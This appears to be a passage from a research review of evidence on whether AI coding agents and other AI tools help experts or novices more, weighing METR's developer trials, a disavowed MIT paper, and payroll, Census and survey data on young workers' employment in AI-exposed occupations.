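A coding agent takes an instruction, edits files, runs programs and returns a finished change. The developer writes less code and spends more time specifying and reviewing the work. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened in 2025 when companies began using the agent in Cursor, a code editor. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' blog posts, organisations merged 39 percent more pull requests after the agent arrived, and developers with more experience accepted more of its code.

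The acceptance rate was 6 percent higher for each standard deviation of experience. If a typical developer accepted half of the agent's changes, a developer with one standard deviation more experience would accept about 53 percent. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, in the newsletter RDEL, reports that developers with that much more experience were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to have the agent plan before writing code. People who planned first accepted more of their agent's work, whatever their experience. Most users skipped this step, and nearly two-thirds of first messages asked the agent to implement code, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

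These differences are small, and acceptance is a poor measure of who gains. Experienced developers may accept more code because their clearer instructions produce better code, or because they are more confident and review it less carefully. A junior who rejects a bad change has done the right thing. The 39 percent increase is for whole organisations, so it doesn't show whose output grew. Sarkar's results suggest that experience helps people direct an agent, but not that senior developers gain more from having one.

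LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) reports that GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, found that the people getting the most from AI coding tools were already top performers. An obvious weakness of this finding is that strong programmers may have taken up the tools sooner or used them more, and they would have produced more than their colleagues anyway.

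There is better evidence on how much the kind of tool matters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared those who took up a tool with similar developers who didn't. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work in conversation with the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by 50 percent, and closer to release the gain shrank to 30 percent.

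So a large part of the extra code doesn't turn into extra software. People still have to decide what is worth building and whether a change is safe to release. If those decisions take experience, a firm whose agents write more code will depend more on its senior developers. But the figures compare tools and stages of production, so the claim that seniors are the bottleneck is an inference.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

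People still cite a trial from the first half of 2025 to argue that AI doesn't help experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects they were working on, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent.

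That result is now of historical interest, because the tools tested are out of date. The trial also included no novices, so it could not have shown which group gains more.

METR began a second trial, of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, in August 2025 and published the results in a February 2026 update. With AI, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time (plausible range 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The ranges also overlap too much to show that the returning developers gained more, and both groups were experienced.

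METR calls these data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

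An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some idea of how much the missing tasks could change the estimate. METR's data imply an overall speed-up of about 6 percent, which rises to about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favor large effects.

Asking people directly about their gains avoids the problem of refusals, but their estimates may be wrong. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question, and at 3 times in speed. But the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. If novices and experts misjudge their own gains by different amounts, a survey could be wrong about which group gains more, as well as about the size of the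 gains.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that nobody has reason to refuse, because every participant gets an AI model. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

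The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But few employers in late 2026 are deciding whether to use AI at all, and whether AI substitutes for novices depends on what happens as models improve. Running the same design with both novices and experts would show whose output a better model raises more.

METR has also measured what models can do by themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

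AI models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

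### A disavowed study of scientists

One widely cited paper reported a larger advantage for experts than any of these studies, but readers should disregard it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described an AI tool for discovering materials at a large American company's research laboratory. It claimed that the tool nearly doubled the output of the top scientists and did little for the bottom third. In May 2025 MIT disavowed the paper, saying it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion.

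The paper's explanation has to be discarded along with its numbers. According to the paper, top scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth pursuing, while others wasted time on false leads. This can't be used to support the Kenyan trial's findings, even though it sounds much like what happened there. Articles from before May 2025 may rely on this paper for the claim that AI favours experts, so their citations are worth checking.

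### What predicts who gains

Experts seem most likely to gain more when someone has to judge the AI's answer before using it. The Kenyan trial fits this pattern. The writing experiment is consistent with it too, since the task didn't depend on that judgment and weak writers lost nothing by handing in raw ChatGPT output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI teaching materials, similarly concludes from earlier research that gaps between users narrowed where the AI was reliable or carried expertise that weaker users lacked, and widened where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. One of its examples of narrowing is a 2024 study by Liao and colleagues, in which inexperienced e-commerce sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

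The customer-support study doesn't fit this rule well. Agents ignored most of the suggestions they saw, so they were judging suggestions all day, and novices still gained most. Copilot users also have to judge each suggestion. Perhaps the need to judge matters less than how hard a bad answer is to spot and how much damage it does. A clumsy reply to a customer and a line of code that doesn't run are both easy to recognise, but bad business advice can look just like good advice.

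Judging AI output is also a separate skill, which long experience in a job may not teach. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people standing in for early-career workers taught themselves a technical subject, either with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average. Skill at prompting the model and at filtering and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse than they would have without AI. The researchers could not assign the skill at random, so its link to the gains may reflect something else, such as patience. Because all the participants stood in for early-career workers, the experiment also can't show whether experts have more of the skill.

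Whether people choose their own tasks may predict who gains more from AI. Kenyan business owners and open-source programmers decide what to work on, and the stronger or more senior ones did better. Support agents, writers and consultants worked on assigned tasks, and the weaker ones gained more. Debaters have to come up with their own arguments, and *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lists a 2024 study of a university debating competition among those in which the more skilled gained more.

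Freedom to choose tasks does not reliably explain when experts gain more. Strong and weak business owners in Kenya asked the AI similar questions, so the gap between them didn't come from choosing better problems. The developers in METR's first trial chose their own tasks, and AI slowed them down. Freedom to choose can also make experts appear to gain more than they do relative to novices. A senior developer who can give the agent only the jobs that suit it will show a large gain in the records, even if the agent would have helped a junior just as much with the same jobs.

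In these studies, whether a tool makes suggestions or acts alone doesn't consistently predict whether novices or experts gain more. Copilot and the support assistant made suggestions and helped novices more, while Sarkar's findings on agents lean toward experts gaining more. But the Kenyan assistant also only gave advice, and it helped strong performers and hurt weak ones. ChatGPT wrote entire press releases, and weak writers gained most. Daniotti's data end in 2024, before agents such as Claude Code came into wide use, and senior developers were already gaining more.

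An agent takes over the writing and leaves people to give the instructions and check the result. When a test can show whether the result is right, little checking remains, and a novice with an agent may do as well as an expert. An employer may then need fewer of both. Experts are most likely to keep an advantage where no test exists, as with METR's request for new evaluations, because a person then has to recognise that the work isn't good enough.

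Of these conditions, the evidence best supports the one in which users must judge the AI's answer, though mainly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The strongest evidence for it from real businesses is one trial of GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

| Setting | Tool | Who gained | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses in Kenya | Adviser built on GPT-4 | Strong businesses, probably; weak ones lost | Randomised; good evidence of a gap, weaker evidence of its cause |
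| Open-source programming in the US, 2019–24 | AI coding tools in general | Senior developers; no detectable gain for early-career ones | Observational; compares each developer with the same developer at other times |
| Companies using Cursor, 2025 | Coding agent | Organisations as a whole; experienced developers accepted more of its code | Observational; acceptance is not output |
| Open-source projects, early 2025 | Code editor with AI | Nobody; experienced developers were slower | Randomised by task; 16 people, no novices, old tools |
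| Open-source projects, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | Experienced developers, probably | Randomised by task, but many people and tasks were missing |
| Self-study of a technical subject | Language model | People skilled at prompting and checking | Access randomised, skill not; no experts |

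## Reading payroll records and official statistics on young workers

Payroll records show how many people a firm employs and when they joined, whereas experimenters cannot measure the output of people it decided not to hire. The best-known study of these records, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, sets out six facts in its August 2026 version. Total employment shows no sign of widespread losses from AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen 19 percent behind that of the same age group in less exposed occupations, and the gap has kept widening. The gap comes from reduced hiring, appears mainly where people use AI to automate work, and shows up in headcount rather than base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all six facts as descriptive and have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

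### Whom the payroll data cover

The payroll company ADP serves American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only the firms whose records cover every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They count full-time workers under 70 at those firms, which gives them between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month. Keeping the same firms throughout stops the figures from jumping whenever ADP wins or loses a client. It also leaves out new firms and firms that closed, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. Employment in the sample rose 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent in official national figures.

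The sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Exposed occupations are also more common in it than in the country as a whole. Each exposure quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, so the number of workers can differ between quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners, home health aides and construction labourers. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. It also includes chief executives, which may surprise readers who take exposure to mean that a job is at risk.

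ADP has a job title for only about 70 percent of workers. Where one is missing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues take it from the same person's earlier or later records. They say this choice doesn't drive their findings. The direction is the same without it, but the fall in employment is smaller. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile was 12 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022 with the missing titles filled in, and 8 percent lower without them.

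### What the 19 percent measures

Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 570 worked in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and 430 in the other three. By June 2026, employment had fallen 11 percent in the exposed occupations, to 507, and risen 10 percent in the others, to 473. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would have employed 627 young people. They employed 120 fewer than that, or 19 percent.

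The exposed occupations therefore employ 63 fewer young people, young people as a group hold 20 fewer jobs, and the shortfall is 120. Anyone who writes that 19 percent of young workers in exposed occupations have lost their jobs is counting the shortfall as job losses. There may have been no job losses at all, because headcount also falls when firms don't replace young workers who leave or turn 26.

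A gap of this size barely changes total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, so the 120 missing jobs amount to less than 1 percent of all jobs. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The fast growth of surviving firms distorts the shortfall less than it distorts the two employment changes used to calculate it. If that growth has inflated employment in both groups by 3 percent, the true changes are a fall of about 14 percent in one and a rise of about 7 percent in the other, but the ratio between the groups is still 0.81.

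Older workers in the same occupations are the most useful comparison for the question of novices and experts. Employment grew by about 10 percent among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles, as it did among young people in less exposed work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed quintiles within each age group, using firms with records back to 2018. The gap was 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25 and 5 points at ages 26 to 30, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. From age 31, the gap was close to zero.

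That is evidence that something has reduced the employment of young workers in particular, but not that AI complements experts. If it did, employment of experts should have grown faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere, and it has only kept pace.

### Why the headline went from 13 to 16 to 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13 percent in the August 2025 version of the study and 16 percent in the November 2025 version. They calculated those figures differently from the later, higher one, so comparing them does not show that the gap has grown by half.

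The earlier figures come from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm. Suppose a retailer employs young people in its offices, where jobs are more exposed to AI, and in its warehouses, where they are less exposed. If it cuts both groups by 10 percent in a bad year, the regression attributes the cut to the firm and finds no effect of exposure. If it cuts office staff by 20 percent and warehouse staff by 5 percent, the regression measures the difference. The kept-pace figure adds up headcounts, so it also includes any jobs lost because exposed occupations were common at struggling firms. The regression also compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed, while the kept-pace figure compares the top two quintiles with the other three.

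| Version | Data up to | Headline | Within-firm decline, most exposed quintile | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 11.7 log points | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | 15 log points | Not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 5.3 log points (could be chance) | 19% |

A log point is roughly 1 percent when changes are small. Converted exactly, a decline of 11.7 log points is 11 percent and a decline of 15 is 14 percent, so both earlier headline figures seem to have been slightly too high.

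On the kept-pace measure, the gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, but the within-firm estimate shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. When they applied the August 2025 rules about which firms to include, the decline for the most exposed quintile was less than half the original estimate. The decline for the next most exposed quintile persisted, at 12.8 log points. With looser rules that include smaller firms, the declines are 6.8 log points for the most exposed quintile and 11.3 for the next, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

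This revision matters because a firm that replaces novices with AI should be changing its own mix of staff. If the within-firm gap is smaller than the overall one, part of the 19 percent probably comes from differences between firms. However, a company that employs only software developers adds nothing to the within-firm estimate, because nobody there works in a less exposed occupation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample.

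The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three work, publishes a monthly dashboard based on ADP records. In its 21 October 2026 update, the Lab says the declines for young workers in exposed occupations have deepened, but it doesn't give a new kept-pace figure.

The Lab's growth rates for men and women suggest that the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles has recently widened more slowly. Among women aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile fell 5.4 percent over the past year, compared with an average of 4.5 percent a year since November 2022. Employment in the least exposed quintile also fell, by 3.6 percent, although it has grown by an average of 1.3 percent a year since 2022. The gap therefore grew by about 2 points in the past year, compared with an average of nearly 6. Among young men, it grew by about 4 points, compared with an average of 5. The least exposed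 quintile holds only 6 percent of the sample's workers, so this slowdown may not last.

### Hiring, departures and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They divide each twelve-month total by headcount a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for every age group, in both more and less exposed occupations. For young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one, while separations fell at least as much. A wave of layoffs would have made separations fall less in the most exposed quintile.

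Some evidence points to layoffs as well as hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

A general hiring freeze could produce some of the same pattern without AI. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. In a warehouse, workers who started at 19 replace them in the age group when they turn 22. An accounting firm recruits mostly people who already have degrees, so it has few younger employees to replace those who turn 26. If both employers stopped hiring on the same day, the number of workers in this age group would fall faster at the accounting firm.

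Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed jobs recruit at more similar ages. So a hiring freeze probably isn't the whole explanation, though it may have widened the gap.

If young workers had accepted lower pay to stay employed, headcount alone would understate the fall in demand for them. Their average base pay, adjusted for inflation, has moved in much the same way in exposed and less exposed occupations. This average could mislead, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had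 no clear relationship with exposure.

Falling base pay is therefore not hiding a larger fall in demand. But ADP's measure leaves out bonuses, commission, overtime and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in many exposed occupations.

Steady pay is also weak evidence against the idea that young people have stopped applying, since a shortage of applicants would normally push pay up. Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, although the difference has since shrunk. Fewer applicants could explain the faster growth, but so could firms cutting their lowest-paid junior jobs first.

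### Software development and customer service

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update, employment fell sharply for the youngest developers, fell modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grew for everyone else. The decline may therefore be spreading to developers with several years of experience.

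Customer service employment shows a similar pattern, falling noticeably among workers up to about age 30 and growing among older workers. The pattern disappears or reverses in less exposed occupations. Employment trends differ little by age among stock clerks, and the youngest group has grown fastest among home health aides.

The two findings are most directly comparable in customer service, because it is also the occupation in which an AI assistant raised novices' output by more than a third. But most of the agents in that experiment worked outside the United States, and the American payroll records can't show whether the work young Americans would have done went to software, older colleagues or call centres abroad.

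The fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations doesn't depend on programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.0 points instead of 19.3. But employment of young workers rose in about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60 percent of the least exposed.

### Automating and complementary use

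Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude to separate AI that does a job from AI that helps someone do it. They scored each occupation on automation, complementary use (Anthropic's "augmentation") and overall use, then estimated how each score was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
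| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 (could be chance) | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (could be chance) | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (could be chance) | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (could be chance) | +1.5 (weak evidence) |

*Difference in employment growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each score.*

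Among occupations with the same overall use and the same complementary use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points less in those one standard deviation higher on automation. For people over 50, the shortfall was less than 1 point. With newer usage data, from September 2025 to April 2026, the shortfall for the youngest group is 8.4 points and the pattern by age is much the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is hard to explain by anything that affects all knowledge work equally. It is stronger evidence that AI substitutes for novices than that it complements experts. The gains for older workers are small, and the occupations with the highest shares of complementary use include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, for whom demand can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. There is also no sign that complementary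 use helps novices. The estimate for ages 22 to 25 is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, and it turns slightly negative in the newer data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't look up whether a particular firm uses AI, because ADP removes firms' names. As a rough substitute, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in those with the lightest use. States with heavy Claude use may also have more technology companies, so this comparison adds only a little evidence.

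### Census records of employers

Government data aren't limited to firms that buy payroll services from ADP. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Tucker at the Census Bureau, uses administrative records that link employers to their workers to examine employment among people aged 22 to 24. The records don't give occupations, so Tucker scored each industry in each state for AI exposure. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, young workers' employment, statistically adjusted, fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

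Tucker's result confirms the direction of the ADP shortfall in data that don't depend on ADP's clients, and the association appears in most sectors of the economy. The 12 percent figure can't be used to check the exact size of the shortfall, because the ages and comparison groups differ. Scoring exposure by industry is also cruder than scoring it by occupation, because a receptionist and a janitor at the same software company count as equally exposed. Mixing them probably makes the measured effect smaller.

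Tucker also found that fewer hires were the main cause of the fall, and that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. But a hiring rate can recover even if young people's prospects haven't. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, and each year 40 leave and it hires 40 to replace them. Its hiring rate is 40 percent. If it cuts hiring to 32 a year and 40 percent of its young workers still leave each year, their number falls until it reaches 80. Then 32 leave and 32 are hired each year, so the hiring rate is back at 40 percent, even though the industry is hiring a fifth fewer young people than before.

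The drop in hires came immediately after ChatGPT's release. The order of events is consistent with automation, but the speed of the drop somewhat weakens the case for it, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks.

### Where a national survey disagrees

The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, records both age and occupation. From 2022 to 2024, it shows employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points. Sampling error in the survey can't explain the discrepancy, because its margin of error extends only to 5.5 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, to match ADP's coverage, barely changes the result.

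| Sector | Gap in ADP | Gap in the survey (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |

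*Growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points.*

The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment rising 13 percent in the most exposed occupations and falling 12 percent in the least exposed.

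Part of that may be an artefact of how the survey is weighted. Each respondent represents a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau changed those weights substantially for 2024 after revising its migration estimates. It advises users to compare percentages rather than totals where they can. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the gap in education, health and public administration shrank from 24.5 points to 11.2 and the overall gap in the survey grew from 2.2 points to 4.7, but most of the difference from ADP remained.

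A larger share of the young people in the ADP sample are also in professional, information and financial services, 34 percent compared with 22 percent in the survey. By a rough calculation, weighting ADP's sector gaps by the survey's mix of sectors would lower the overall gap only from about 13 points to about 11. The sources differ mainly in what they show within sectors, above all in schools, hospitals and government.

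The national shortfall is therefore probably smaller than 19 percent, though the survey's data stop in 2024 and the ADP gap has widened since. The evidence for a large decline is much stronger in white-collar services, where both sources show one, than in the economy as a whole. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may also have found exposed work at employers outside the ADP sample, in which case they add to the measured shortfall even though they have jobs.

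### What a small survey can detect

The Current Population Survey, which the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, is more up to date. It covers about 60,000 households a month, which is enough for national totals but not for young workers in a single occupation. In a typical month it includes 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

In a simple random sample, a count of 36 developers could easily be off by a third in either direction, and the change between two such counts could be off by nearly half. A real fall of 20 percent would be indistinguishable from random error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimates for single occupations often jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. The ADP sample contains between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25. Its size removes most of the random error, but not the error that comes from an unrepresentative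 set of firms.

Researchers can get larger samples from the survey by pooling months and looking at broader groups. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did this for people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports their estimates of the group's summer unemployment rate as 7.3 percent in 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024.

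Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or to people of the same age without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher than the official one, but it did not rise significantly either.

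Other unemployment figures support the same conclusion. *Class of 2026*, published by the Economic Policy Institute think tank, notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. It argues that AI is therefore unlikely to be driving the weakness, since graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI. Economists at SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, report that unemployment is rising in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed.

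News reports often rely on a weaker comparison. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers overall. New graduates are looking for a first job, so a higher rate doesn't by itself point to AI. It would suggest an AI effect only if the gap had grown more than other causes would explain.

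### How hiring can fall without a jump in unemployment

Unemployment depends on both how many jobs there are and how many people want work. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop assistant adds to the employment shortfall in exposed occupations but doesn't count as unemployed. Neither does a graduate who goes back to university, and Fairlie and Wu leave students out of their sample.

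The ADP example of 1,000 young workers shows how small the effect on unemployment might be. Suppose another 64 were looking for work in November 2022, making the unemployment rate 6 percent. By June 2026, exposed occupations employed 63 fewer young workers and less exposed ones employed 43 more, a net loss of 20 jobs. If those 20 people all became unemployed, the rate would rise to just under 8 percent. A 19 percent shortfall is compatible with a rise of less than two points in unemployment, or with no rise if those 20 people stopped looking.

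A survey could easily miss a rise of that size. If it interviewed 1,000 different graduates each summer and the true unemployment rate was about 7 percent, the measured rate would have to change by more than roughly two points between two summers to rule out chance. The finding of no significant increase makes a surge in graduate unemployment unlikely, but a rise of a point or so remains possible.

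Unemployment by occupation has another weakness as a test of entry-level hiring. The survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so people who have never worked aren't assigned one. SIEPR's comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations may therefore miss graduates whom firms decided not to hire, or count them under a summer job they had as students.

Fairlie and Wu's choice of years also limits what they could find. They compare 2026 with the previous four years, reasoning that 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. But in the ADP records, the shortfall had already reached 15 percent by July 2025. If AI was reducing the hiring of graduates before 2026, their baseline already includes part of the effect.

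## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

The 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records comes from comparing occupations, so it can't show whether the employers who hired fewer young people were using AI. If AI is responsible, junior employment should have fallen more at firms that adopted it than at similar firms that didn't. Hosseini and Lichtinger found such a gap in the United States, of about 9 percent. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that early-career employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces.

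If two accounting firms have the same mix of jobs but only one builds AI into its bookkeeping in 2023, they still have the same exposure score, so a comparison of occupations does not capture the difference between them. Comparing the two firms directly comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, because a recession or a change in tax law would hit both.

The drawback of comparing firms is that a firm may adopt AI because it already planned to employ fewer juniors, whereas firms do not choose an occupation's exposure score. Researchers also need a way to identify which firms use AI, and every measure has gaps. Job adverts for AI staff miss firms that buy a finished product. Records of payments to AI suppliers miss both the free versions that employees use and the AI bundled with office software. Survey answers depend on how much the respondent knows about the firm's policy.

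### Identifying adopters from their job adverts

Hosseini and Lichtinger took their data from Revelio Labs, which combines LinkedIn profiles with job adverts. They kept 281,111 American firms that had filled at least 20 positions between January 2021 and March 2025, and used the profiles to track employment back to 2015. Juniors, whom they define as people at entry or junior rank, make up 55 percent of staff at the average firm, so they are a much broader group than the 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll study.

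They then searched almost 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "large language model" and "prompt engineering". About 603,000, or three in every thousand, contained at least one. From these, they used a language model to pick out the 131,845 adverts for someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert. This gave 10,433 adopters, which make up 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the jobs.

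An insurer counts as an adopter if it advertises for an engineer to connect a chatbot to its claims system, but not if it buys 5,000 ChatGPT licences without advertising a job. The method can also count firms that don't use AI as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger told the language model to exclude companies that produce AI, but when they read some of the adverts, they found firms recruiting people to install it for clients. They kept these firms as adopters, reasoning that a firm that sells such help almost certainly uses AI too.

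The study checks its adopter label against how employees describe their own jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions that mention generative AI rose more at adopters (about 3.5 percentage points) than at other firms (0.7 points). But these terms already appeared in 2.9 percent of adopters' descriptions in early 2021, compared with 0.8 percent elsewhere. ChatGPT didn't exist then, which suggests that many adopters were already unusually technical firms.

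### The fall in junior employment

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved almost in parallel at adopters and non-adopters. In the first quarter of 2023, it began to fall at adopters relative to non-adopters. After six quarters, in mid-2024, the relative decline had reached about 9 percent. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so, with no visible break when ChatGPT arrived. This is some evidence that AI substitutes for juniors, but little evidence that it complements seniors, because in that case senior employment growth at adopters should have sped up.

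A firm that adopts AI might also cut staff for an unrelated reason, such as losing a big client. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter. They also allowed for differences in how each broad industry treated juniors and seniors over time. They again found a relative fall of about 9 percent.

The fall was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI. But between 2018 and 2022, adopters had been adding juniors faster in these jobs than in the least exposed ones, and the difference, measured against non-adopters, had grown by about 14 log points. Roughly half of that gain disappeared between late 2022 and early 2025, while the equivalent figure for seniors kept rising and reached 22 log points. AI could explain why the figure fell for juniors but not for seniors. Another possible explanation is that firms had recruited many junior programmers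 and analysts over five years and decided they had enough.

The timing is also awkward, because the fall began before most of the adopters had advertised for anyone to bring in AI. These comparisons count a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it placed its first AI advert in 2025. Only about 30 firms a month placed a first advert before 2023, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to take over.

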